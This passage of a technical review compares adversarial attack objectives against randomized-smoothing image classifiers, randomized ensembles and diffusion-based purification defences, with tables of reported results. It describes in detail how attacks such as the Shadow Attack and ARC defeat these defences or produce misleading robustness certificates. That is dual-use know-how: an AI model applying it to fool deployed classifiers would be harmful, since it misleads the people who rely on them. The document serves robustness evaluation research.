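The choice of images also matters. A certified image starts with most of its votes on the correct class, and one with R = 0.58 starts with 99% of them. On such images, the average-loss and averaged-prediction attacks start in similar directions. If averaging the loss weakened the attack here, it probably did so late in the search, when the classifier already misclassified many of the noisy copies.

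Cohen and colleagues do not report how many votes they used to confirm each success, or whether they counted an abstention as one.

### Was the attack ineffective?

Salman and colleagues write that Cohen and colleagues found attacks on the average loss "not to be effective". The earlier paper instead presents the two success rates as a measure of how tight the certificate is.

The 17% success rate at 1.5R is hard to interpret without knowing how many images had an adversarial example within that distance. If one in five did, the attack found 85% of the adversarial examples it could have found, compared with 17% if every image had one. At 2R, the attack changed the answer on more than half of the images that the system had classified correctly and certified, so the description "not effective" is hard to defend.

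Cullen and colleagues make a different mistake about the same experiment. They say that Cohen and colleagues gave no quantitative measure of how well their attack performed, but Cohen and colleagues report both rates in their main text.

The experiments of Salman and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because none of their figures includes the average-loss attack. Comparing the two papers doesn't help, because almost everything else differs along with the objective.

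| | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Average loss | Loss of the averaged prediction |
| Images | ImageNet, correctly classified and certified | CIFAR-10 test images |
| Base network | 50 layers | 110 layers |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | Best of four at each radius |
| Search radius | 1.5 or 2 times each image's certified radius | The same for every image |
| Noise draws per step | 1,000 | 1 to 128 |
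| Steps | 20, each of length 0.1 | 20, each a tenth of the search radius |
| Reported result | Share of images fooled | Accuracy that remained |

The step lengths also favoured SmoothAdv, which could always travel twice the search radius, whereas the average-loss attack could barely reach the edge of its largest search regions.

A fair test would use the same images, networks, radii, steps and noise draws, and change only whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging. Neither team reports such a test, though it would require only changing one line of code and running the attack a second time.

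### Aiming for a confident wrong answer

The average loss has done much better in a targeted attack with no limit on the ℓ2 norm. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed this attack in *Breaking certified defenses* to produce images that a smoothed classifier mislabels and certifies with a large radius. The certificate is still true, but a user who takes a large radius as a sign that the label is right will trust the wrong label.

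For a chosen wrong class t, the Shadow Attack minimises the mean of −log F_t over 400 noisy copies of the picture. Three penalties replace the usual norm limit and keep the change hard to notice. The first penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, the second large overall shifts in colour, and the third unequal changes to red, green and blue. The attack can therefore lighten or darken broad areas of a picture, making a change that has a large norm but doesn't look unnatural.

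Ghiasi and colleagues ran 300 gradient steps for each target class and kept the best result. They tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation. The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A stricter version, which changed all three colour channels identically, succeeded on 98.5%. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook with a large certified radius.

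The next table gives the average certified radii of natural and attacked images. Its last column uses R = σΦ⁻¹(p) to convert the attacked images' average radius into the vote share p that would give that radius.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images | Matching share for the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 92% |
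| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 80% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 89% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 74% |

Ghiasi and colleagues say that the attacked images had larger radii on average across their networks and noise levels. Their figures support this on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they support it only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is tiny. At the two higher noise levels, the attacked ImageNet images had clearly smaller radii, perhaps partly because Ghiasi and colleagues tried so few of the possible targets.

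Even the lowest share in the table is well above half, so minimising a targeted average loss can win votes. This agrees with the guarantee that a low enough targeted loss ensures a majority for the target. The objective also suits an attacker who wants a large false certificate, because that requires fooling nearly every noisy copy. The extra effort that Salman and colleagues criticised is therefore useful here.

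We can infer little from this result about attacks with a tight ℓ2 limit. Under such a limit, the attacker often cannot fool the classifier on every noise draw and must choose which draws to pursue, and averaging the losses can lead to a bad choice. With enough freedom to change the picture, this conflict between draws may hardly arise. Ghiasi and colleagues also did not run their attack with the softmax outputs averaged first, so their experiments don't show whether that would have produced larger radii or needed smaller changes.

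### Using the certificate to choose the steps

Cullen and colleagues' attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a smoothed classifier's prediction. It computes the certified radius at each point it visits and uses these radii in two ways.

While the image still has its original label, no adversarial example can exist within the certified radius of the current point, so the attack aims to step just beyond that radius, subject to a minimum and a maximum step length. Once the label has changed, every point within the new point's certified radius has the same wrong label. The attack can then move the image back towards the original by almost that radius, and it will still be misclassified. Repeating this shrinks the perturbation.

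An attack counts as a success only if the wrong class leads by more than the sampling error, so that the adversarial example has a certified radius above zero.

Cullen and colleagues applied every attack in their comparison to averaged Gumbel-softmax scores. They mention EOT as an alternative that attacks each noisy sample separately, but they call it numerically inefficient and do not test it. Their results therefore cannot show what happens when an attack computes the loss on each noisy sample and then averages the losses.

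They also computed the certified radii from the averaged scores, so their figures describe a classifier that differs somewhat from the vote-counting one and may be easier to attack. In *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues compared several ways for a defence to combine its noisy predictions. They argue that averaging softmax outputs is easier to overcome than voting, because even an attack that changes none of the individual predictions raises the outputs of competing classes, which shifts the average.

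The comparison included PGD, AutoAttack, and two older attacks designed to find small perturbations, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. These are the results at σ = 0.50. The median norms and median excess over the certified radius include only successful attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | Median norm | Excess over R | ImageNet: success | Median norm | Excess over R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
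| Certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |
| DeepFool | 88% | 2.44 | 504% | 56% | 2.89 | 654% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 3.13 | 432% | 53% | 33.22 | 4,747% |
| AutoAttack | 94% | 4.00 | 493% | not run | | |

On CIFAR-10, the new attack and PGD succeeded about equally often, but the new attack's median perturbation was 10% smaller and it ran about four times as fast. PGD on averaged scores is close to SmoothAdv, so the comparison is fair evidence that better step control helps once the attacker has averaged the outputs. The new attack's margin objective may also explain some of the gain.

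On ImageNet, the new attack's median perturbation was almost half as large as PGD's, but it fooled only 63% of images, while PGD fooled 82%. If the images that only PGD fooled were harder, they would have raised PGD's median. At σ = 1.00, the new attack fooled 52% of images and PGD fooled 91%. Cullen and colleagues suspect that they did not let the new attack take long enough steps on ImageNet. They also tuned PGD and Carlini–Wagner on only 50 ImageNet images, because the attacks were slow. Carlini–Wagner's median perturbation was 33, about sixteen times PGD's, which seems to reflect poor tuning more than a property of smoothed classifiers.

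These numbers can be roughly compared with those for the average-loss attack of Cohen and colleagues. On ImageNet at σ = 0.50, the new attack fooled the classifier within 2.27 times the certified radius on about 31% of the images it tried, which was half of its successes. The average-loss attack fooled 53% within twice the certified radius. Its rate is higher at a smaller multiple of the radius, but the networks, noise levels, certificates and tests of success all differ, so the comparison can't show which attack is better. It also gives no more reason to call the average-loss attack ineffective than that attack's own success rates do.

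Dividing by the certified radius can also mislead when the certified radii are very small. Cullen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on larger networks trained with the method of Zhai and colleagues, which directly increases certified radii. At σ = 0.50, the new attack's median perturbation was 1.09, not far above the 0.83 in the table, but its median excess over the certified radius rose from 56% to 2,875% because the certified radii were far smaller.

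Cullen and colleagues attribute the small certificates to the networks. That is surprising, because their figures imply typical radii of around 0.04, while Zhai and colleagues measured averages of about 0.7 for their own networks at the same noise level. The radii may be small partly because Cullen and colleagues computed them from averaged soft scores, which can be much lower than the vote shares.

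### Attacks that see only the predicted label

Maho and colleagues studied attackers who cannot see the network's weights or scores. Such an attacker submits pictures, reads the predicted labels, and looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The researchers tried three such attacks, RayS, SurFree and HopSkipJump, on 200 ImageNet pictures, with up to 2,000 queries each.

Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points at σ = 0.05 and about 12 at σ = 0.15. For a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, smoothing at σ = 0.25 also lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

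All three attacks use bisection. Starting from the original picture and a misclassified one, the attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. A smoothed classifier that takes few votes gives random answers near its decision boundary, so the bisection can settle on the wrong point. This weakens HopSkipJump most, because it then estimates the direction of the boundary by querying many points around the one it found. If that point is not on the boundary, all the queries may return the same label, which sometimes made the attack crash. RayS depends least on bisection, and its performance fell the least.

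As a result, the defence did better against all three attacks when it used fewer votes. These attacks learned only from the defence's answers, and more votes made those answers more reliable. Salman and colleagues found that more votes helped the defence. The two results are compatible because Salman and colleagues computed gradients from the base classifier, so random answers did not hinder their attack, and extra votes reduced abstentions.

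The average perturbations in this study were at least 30 times the certified radius. One of the networks had the same architecture, dataset and noise level as the one Cohen and colleagues attacked, and was also trained on noisy images. Their gradient attack changed the answer on more than half of the certified images with perturbations no larger than twice the certified radius. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a few very robust images can dominate an average. Even so, most of the factor of 30 probably comes from the limits of the black-box search, which probably missed much closer adversarial examples.

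Maho and colleagues conclude that a little noise and few votes are enough for a practical defence, but this holds only against attackers who see just the labels and have to learn from them. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) used the attack of Salman and colleagues, which needs the network's weights. They found that smoothing was not effective on networks trained without noise, whereas training with noise gave some robustness even without smoothing.

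Black-box attacks of this kind use no softmax loss, so they are evidence about the search method and the attacker's access, but not about whether to average losses or predictions. None of the experiments by Cohen, Salman, Ghiasi, Cullen, Maho and their respective colleagues compares the average-loss and averaged-prediction attacks using the same number of steps and noise draws.

### Weak attacks or loose certificates?

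A smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack is usually higher than its certified accuracy. A stronger attack would narrow this gap by lowering the accuracy under attack, and a better certificate would narrow it by raising the certified accuracy.

The gap is moderate for the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues. Salman and colleagues attacked those networks with SmoothAdv, using 128 noise draws per step, and found that accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of their own networks. The newer networks' certified accuracies are therefore an upper limit on the older networks' accuracy under this attack. The table uses the best network at each radius.

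| ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, networks of Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Certified accuracy, networks of Salman and colleagues | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

At radius 0.5, for instance, the true robust accuracy of the older networks is at least 43% and below 58%. At none of these radii is more than 16 percentage points left to explain. (Abstentions blur the ceiling slightly, but with 100,000 votes they are few.)

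The same figures show that the newer networks are more robust, regardless of how strong SmoothAdv is. A stronger attack could only lower the older networks' accuracy further, and no attack within the radius can reduce the newer networks' accuracy below their certified accuracy.

Part of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from counting a limited number of votes. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, CERTIFY with α = 0.001 cannot certify a radius above about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. At this noise level, Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1.0. The zero results from the cap, so it is not evidence for or against the existence of adversarial examples at that radius. Any accuracy that remains under attack at radius 1.0 adds to the gap, even if the attack is perfect.

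CERTIFY also adds to the gap because it assumes a single rival class, which forces it to abstain whenever the winning class lacks a clear majority. It abstained on 29.5% of images for the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues that certified best at radii of 1.0 and above. On some of these images, the correct class may have had a clear lead with less than half of the votes.

Bounding the runner-up's share directly means allowing for error in every class's estimate, which loosens the bounds when there are a thousand classes. Delattre and colleagues address this by using a first sample to put the rare classes into a single group, which usually leaves only three to five groups to check. On ImageNet, their method keeps much of the strength of the usual method at small radii and of separate class bounds at large radii. The benefit on a typical image may be small, though, since Cohen and colleagues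 observed that the votes not going to the top class usually go mostly to one rival.

To test how much smoothness contributes, Delattre and colleagues also derived a larger radius for networks whose slope has a known limit. They tried it on LiResNet, a CIFAR-10 network designed to have gentle slopes, which they trained at σ = 0.50 and smoothed at σ = 0.12. The new radius, which relied on an estimated slope, moved the certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack.

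Their formula suggests that smoothness explains much less on ordinary networks. An output with a maximum slope of L needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from one to zero. They estimated a slope of 4.8 for LiResNet, which gives a distance of 0.21, nearly twice the noise level of 0.12. The formula then enlarges the certified radius by about 13% when the averaged output is near one half. The ordinary 110-layer network trained at σ = 0.50 has an estimated slope of 19, which gives a distance of 0.05. If the defender also smooths at 0.50, that distance is a tenth of the noise level, and the radius grows by only about 0.05%. The same calculation gives an increase of less than 0.5% for each of the other 110-layer networks they trained with noise.

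Gentle slopes alone can't explain an adversarial example at twice the certified radius on such a network. A likelier reason is that its decision boundary is not flat. Different noisy copies of the image then need to be pushed in different directions, and no single perturbation is the most effective one for all of them. If so, the certificate is loose because it does not use the shape of the boundary, and an attack that fails between the certified radius and twice that distance may fail because there is no adversarial example to find.

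Weak attacks also contribute to the gap that Delattre and colleagues set out to explain with better certificates, though nobody in this exchange has measured by how much. Delattre and colleagues measured empirical accuracy with ordinary PGD, using 40 steps of length 0.2. They acknowledge that they should ideally have attacked the smoothed classifier directly, and they expect that doing so would have lowered the accuracy slightly. The sample-size experiment by Salman and colleagues, in which SmoothAdv overtook plain PGD, supports this expectation.

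## Comparisons on randomised ensembles and diffusion-based defences

Researchers have compared attack objectives more directly on two other kinds of random defence. A randomised ensemble contains several trained networks and picks one at random for each input. A diffusion-based defence adds noise to an image, removes it with a generative model, and passes the result to a classifier. Both usually answer from a single random draw instead of a vote. This changes the attacker's goal and strengthens the case for averaging the loss.

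### One draw or a vote

In a two-class vote, an attacker gains nothing by raising the share of misclassified draws from 10% to 40%, or from 60% to 90%, because neither change alters the winner. If the defence uses a single draw instead, each change makes a wrong answer 30 percentage points more likely. The attacker then aims to maximise the expected error rate, and any wrong class counts as an error. This rate is the average over draws of a score that is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one.

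The average loss has the same form, with −log s in place of the count, where s is the output for the correct class. Salman and colleagues' objection that the average-loss attack tries to fool nearly every draw is therefore weak here.

But the loss is still only a substitute for the count of errors. Of the earlier perturbations, the average-loss attack selects Q, which causes errors on 20% of draws, over P, which causes them on 60%. The averaged-prediction attack selects S, which causes errors on 40%, over P.

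### A direction that fools neither model

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proposed a randomised ensemble of two networks that seemed much more robust than one network alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argued that the apparent improvement came from a weak attack, PGD on the expected loss. This is the average-loss attack with networks in place of noise draws. The attacker knows the networks and their probabilities and can compute the expected loss exactly as a weighted sum, so sampling noise cannot explain the attack's failures.

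An example with two linear models shows what can go wrong. Each model's decision boundary is 0.9 from the image, and the shortest paths to the two boundaries are 60 degrees apart. The defence picks each model half the time, and the attacker can move the image a distance of 1.

| Direction of the perturbation | Progress towards boundary A | Progress towards boundary B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
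| Straight at boundary A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Midway between the two | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0% |

If PGD starts at the image, both models contribute equally to the gradient, so it moves midway between the directions to their boundaries. It advances towards each boundary by only cos 30°, or 0.87, of the distance it moves. This fools neither model, although PGD could have fooled either one by attacking it alone.

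The cause of the failure depends on how steeply the models' log-odds change with distance. If they change by 1 per unit, the midway perturbation has the higher expected loss, 0.68 compared with 0.63, so even a perfect search would choose it. If they change by 10 per unit, the successful perturbation has the higher expected loss, 0.67 compared with 0.54. PGD started exactly at the image still misses this perturbation because the two gradients stay balanced, which a random start would prevent.

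Averaging the outputs does not fix this example. In the steeper case, the averaged prediction for the correct class is 0.58 at the midway perturbation and 0.63 at the successful one. The averaged-prediction attack therefore selects the unsuccessful midway perturbation, while the expected loss ranks the two correctly.

### The auxiliary classifier

Dbouk and Shanbhag's first theorem generalises the midway direction to any number of linear two-class models. Let αᵢ be the probability of picking model i, wᵢ its weight vector and sᵢ its output for the correct class. The gradient of the expected loss then points along

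± Σ αᵢ(1 − sᵢ)wᵢ

where the sign depends on which class is correct. A single linear model with this sum as its weight vector would give PGD the same direction. Every step against the ensemble is therefore identical to a step against this auxiliary classifier, which changes as the attack proceeds and may not match any member of the ensemble.

Their second theorem is that PGD on the expected loss is inconsistent. They call an attack consistent if it always finds a perturbation within the budget that fools at least one member, when one exists and every member classifies the original image correctly. Their counterexample has two models with opposite weight vectors and decision boundaries at equal distances on either side of the image. The budget is twice that distance, so moving far enough in either direction fools one model. But the two gradients cancel at the image, so PGD never moves.

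This proof depends on a starting point where the gradients cancel exactly. From almost any other start, PGD would move towards one boundary and could cross it. The theorem therefore shows that PGD can fail, but not that it often does. The 60-degree example with gentle slopes is more concerning, because the midway direction maximises the expected loss wherever the search begins.

Dbouk and Shanbhag note that their analysis also covers attacks on averaged logits. It extends to averaged softmax outputs when sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) replaces 1 − sᵢ. The same counterexample works there, so moving the loss outside the average does not make the attack consistent.

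Images like the one in the 60-degree example also make a randomised ensemble worthwhile. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) studied images on which an attacker can fool either of two models but never both at once. They proved that choosing between the models at random beats using the better one only if the share of such images exceeds the difference between the models' error rates under attack. An attack that fails on these images will therefore exaggerate the benefit of the defence.

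### Attacking the members one at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), avoids the blended direction. It goes through the members in order of probability and does the following for each:

1. It treats the network as linear near the current point and estimates the shortest path to its decision boundary.
2. It adds enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool this member, then rescales the result to the permitted size.
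3. It checks which members the new perturbation fools, and keeps it only if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen.

The last step uses the error count instead of a loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC is consistent for linear two-class models, but the proof does not extend to deep networks, where the linear approximation can be wrong.

Even for linear models, ARC may not find the perturbation that fools the most ensemble members. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that finding this perturbation is NP-hard in general, because the problem is equivalent to finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on a set of points. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had pointed out that a perturbation that fools one classifier may not affect the others.

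Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 ensembles built with Pinot and colleagues' method. The first network learns from adversarial examples in the usual way, while the second learns only from adversarial examples made against the first. The second network resists those examples but misclassifies every image when PGD attacks it directly. The defence picks the first network about 90% of the time. This table gives accuracy when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

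| Network | First network alone, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on the expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

The second network adds 9 to 15 percentage points of robustness when measured with PGD on the expected loss. Under ARC, all five ensembles are less robust than the first network is under PGD. The two attacks' results on the ensembles differ by 14 to 20 points here, and by 4 to 14 points under an ℓ2 limit. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, ARC lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 19.5%.

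ARC is a slightly stronger attack than PGD even when there is nothing to average. On the first ResNet-20 alone, ARC leaves 42.4% accuracy and PGD leaves 45.7%. This difference explains only a little of the 20-point gap on the ensemble, but it weakens the claim that adding the second network does harm. The ensemble is 5 points worse than the first network if ARC is used only on the ensemble, but less than 2 points worse if ARC is used on both.

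Searching harder for a high expected loss did not strengthen the attack. On the ResNet-20 ensemble, accuracy under attack was 61.1% without a random start, 62.8% with one, and 63.0% with the best of ten. The ten-start attack keeps the perturbation with the highest expected loss, so it did better on its objective but fooled slightly fewer networks. This is good evidence that the problem was the objective, as in the gentle version of the 60-degree example.

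When the defence picked the first network at least 80% of the time, attacking that network alone worked better than running PGD on either the expected loss or the averaged logits. Those two objectives gave nearly the same results.

### Averaging the outputs of an ensemble

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, broke the same defence by averaging softmax outputs instead of logits. On a CIFAR-10 ensemble of nine-layer networks, accuracy was 60.7% when the attack averaged logits and 37.4% when it averaged outputs. Adversarial examples made for the first network alone gave 54.6%, so ignoring the second network again worked better than averaging the logits.

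A likely reason is that the second network is so easy to fool. The defence seldom picks it, but like the lost draws at Q, it can still dominate an average of losses or logits, though not an average of softmax outputs.

The two teams describe Pinot and colleagues' original attack differently. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that it averaged the loss, while Zhang and colleagues say that it averaged the logits. Pinot and colleagues write in a footnote that averaging the logits is more efficient than averaging the loss, which supports the second account. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that averaging the loss and averaging the logits perform alike on such ensembles, and Zhang and colleagues found that averaging the outputs is much stronger than averaging the logits. These results suggest that averaging the outputs would also beat averaging the loss, though neither team compared those two on this defence.

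Dbouk and Shanbhag did compare them in 2023, on ensembles whose members were all fairly robust. Their label "APGD-L" can mislead, because it meant averaged logits in the 2022 paper but means the expected loss in the 2023 paper. "APGD-S" averages the softmax outputs, and "ARC-R" is a version of ARC that visits the members in random order.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with a limit of 8/255. Each ensemble has five members, or four for ResNet-18, all equally likely to be chosen. "Independent" means that the members were adversarially trained separately, MRBoost is Zhang and colleagues' training method, and BARRE is Dbouk and Shanbhag's.

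| Network | Training | Expected loss (APGD-L) | Averaged outputs (APGD-S) | ARC | ARC-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Independent | 49.31% | 49.34% | 46.73% | 45.77% |
| ResNet-20 | MRBoost | 49.65% | 49.61% | 47.74% | 46.66% |
| ResNet-20 | BARRE | 49.79% | 49.75% | 48.05% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | Independent | 52.94% | 52.91% | 50.68% | 49.57% |
| MobileNetV1 | MRBoost | 51.19% | 51.02% | 49.37% | 48.05% |
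| MobileNetV1 | BARRE | 52.16% | 51.94% | 51.16% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | Independent | 54.50% | 54.49% | 52.42% | 51.43% |
| ResNet-18 | MRBoost | 54.51% | 54.23% | 53.19% | 51.82% |
| ResNet-18 | BARRE | 54.52% | 54.07% | 53.62% | 52.13% |

Averaging the outputs gave a stronger attack than averaging the losses in eight of the nine cases, but never by more than half a point. ARC-R lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 4 points. The choice between averaging losses and averaging outputs therefore made almost no difference here, even with exact expectations. Perhaps no ensemble member was weak enough to dominate the average loss, as the second network in Pinot and colleagues' defence could.

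### How much carries over to voting

The direction that failed in the 60-degree example would be the right one if the defence counted both models' votes. Moving in that direction fools both models at a distance of 1.04, whereas moving straight towards one boundary fools both only at 1.80.

But a similar failure can happen with three votes. Suppose the shortest paths to three linear models' boundaries are at right angles to one another, each boundary is 0.65 away, and the attacker can again move a distance of 1. An attack that starts at the image and gives the models equal weight moves 0.58 towards each boundary and fools none of the models. Aiming between two of the boundaries moves 0.71 towards both and wins two of the three votes. Both the average-loss and averaged-prediction attacks would miss this because they give the three models equal weight.

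The 2022 results on Pinot and colleagues' defence provide little evidence about voting. If the first network had 90% of the votes, it would decide every answer by itself, and the attacker could ignore the second network.

A more informative experiment by Dbouk and Shanbhag used three networks trained with DVERGE, a method meant to give each network different weaknesses, and picked each with probability 1/3. PGD on the expected loss left 43.4% accuracy, and ARC left 14.9%. Each network resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, so fooling just one network per image would have left about 58% accuracy. ARC must often have fooled two or three at once. Since the networks' average accuracy was 14.9%, at least two of the three can have been right on no more than 22% of the images. Most of ARC's perturbations would therefore have left the correct class without a majority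 in a vote.

Results for a defence that picks a model at random do not necessarily hold for one that averages the models' scores. In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag built two linear models and two images, with each model right about a different image. On each image, the wrong model's score is three times as large as the right model's, so averaging the scores gives the wrong answer on both. Picking a model at random gives the right answer half the time on each image, even under a small attack.

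The connection to Gaussian smoothing is even weaker. With a deep network, noisy copies of an input can have conflicting gradients, as the members of an ensemble do, but Dbouk and Shanbhag did not test this. ARC would also be slow against a smoothed classifier, because it would have to process hundreds or thousands of noise samples one at a time.

### EOT as a transfer attack on diffusion-based defences

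DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based defence, has looked weaker with each new evaluation. Its original evaluation reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) recommended PGD with full gradients averaged over random runs, which lowered the figure to 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% from a similar attack with many random runs and PGD steps.

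In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei argue that even such an attack does not suit the defence, because EOT targets many runs combined while the defence's answer comes from a single unseen run. This is the earlier transfer-attack argument. To test it, they controlled the random noise both during the attack and when measuring accuracy.

| Noise during the attack | Noise at the test | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
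|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no averaging | New | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Averaged over random runs (EOT) | New | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| One fixed set | A different fixed set | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| One fixed set | The same fixed set | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The perturbation limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the ImageNet attack used approximate gradients. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made for two different sets of noise had an average correlation of only 0.08, and the correlation between an EOT perturbation and one made for the test noise was 0.17.

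Part of their argument relies on an approximation. They write EOT as an average of the loss gradients over random runs, which exactly equals the gradient of the average loss. They then move the average inside the loss, which turns an average-loss attack into an averaged-prediction attack. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is not exact for cross-entropy, and add that Athalye and colleagues did not discuss the point explicitly. Without this step, EOT maximises the average loss of single runs, which is a reasonable goal for an attacker who cannot predict the next run.

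The fixed-noise attacker in this comparison also has extra knowledge. In the 60-degree example, an attacker who knew which model would answer could always fool it, while one who did not know could succeed only half the time. This difference is real protection as long as the defender's choice stays secret. When Yuezhang and Wei fix the noise, accuracy falls, and they attribute most of the drop to gradient masking, in which randomness hides useful gradients from the attacker. Their experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of the attacker not knowing the noise.

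A stronger EOT attack would help separate them. Yuezhang and Wei predict that averaging over many more runs would bring the attack closer to the fixed-noise direction and lower accuracy further, but none of their attacks on random noise had a correlation above about 0.2. The 59.3% seems to partly reflect a weak attack, since the other two teams measured 46–47%, although their settings differed. A concurrent study, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2025), also recommends fixing the noise and reports 16.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

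Random answers also make an attack's success harder to measure. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion-based defence, using 64 images that were classified correctly at the start. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 of 100 PGD steps, but its lowest value was 21.9%, four images fewer. As with the repeated attempts discussed earlier, reporting the lowest value would mistake luck for progress.

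Combining several runs makes this kind of defence more like a smoothed classifier. Lee and Kim found that combining 40 runs raised accuracy on unattacked images by 8.2 percentage points in one setting, while accuracy under their EOT attack stayed about the same. The attack therefore reduced accuracy by about 8 points more for the combined defence than for a single run. This fits Yuezhang and Wei's view that EOT is better suited to many runs than to one, but the difference may also arise because combining runs corrects random mistakes on unattacked images more easily than mistakes caused by an attack.
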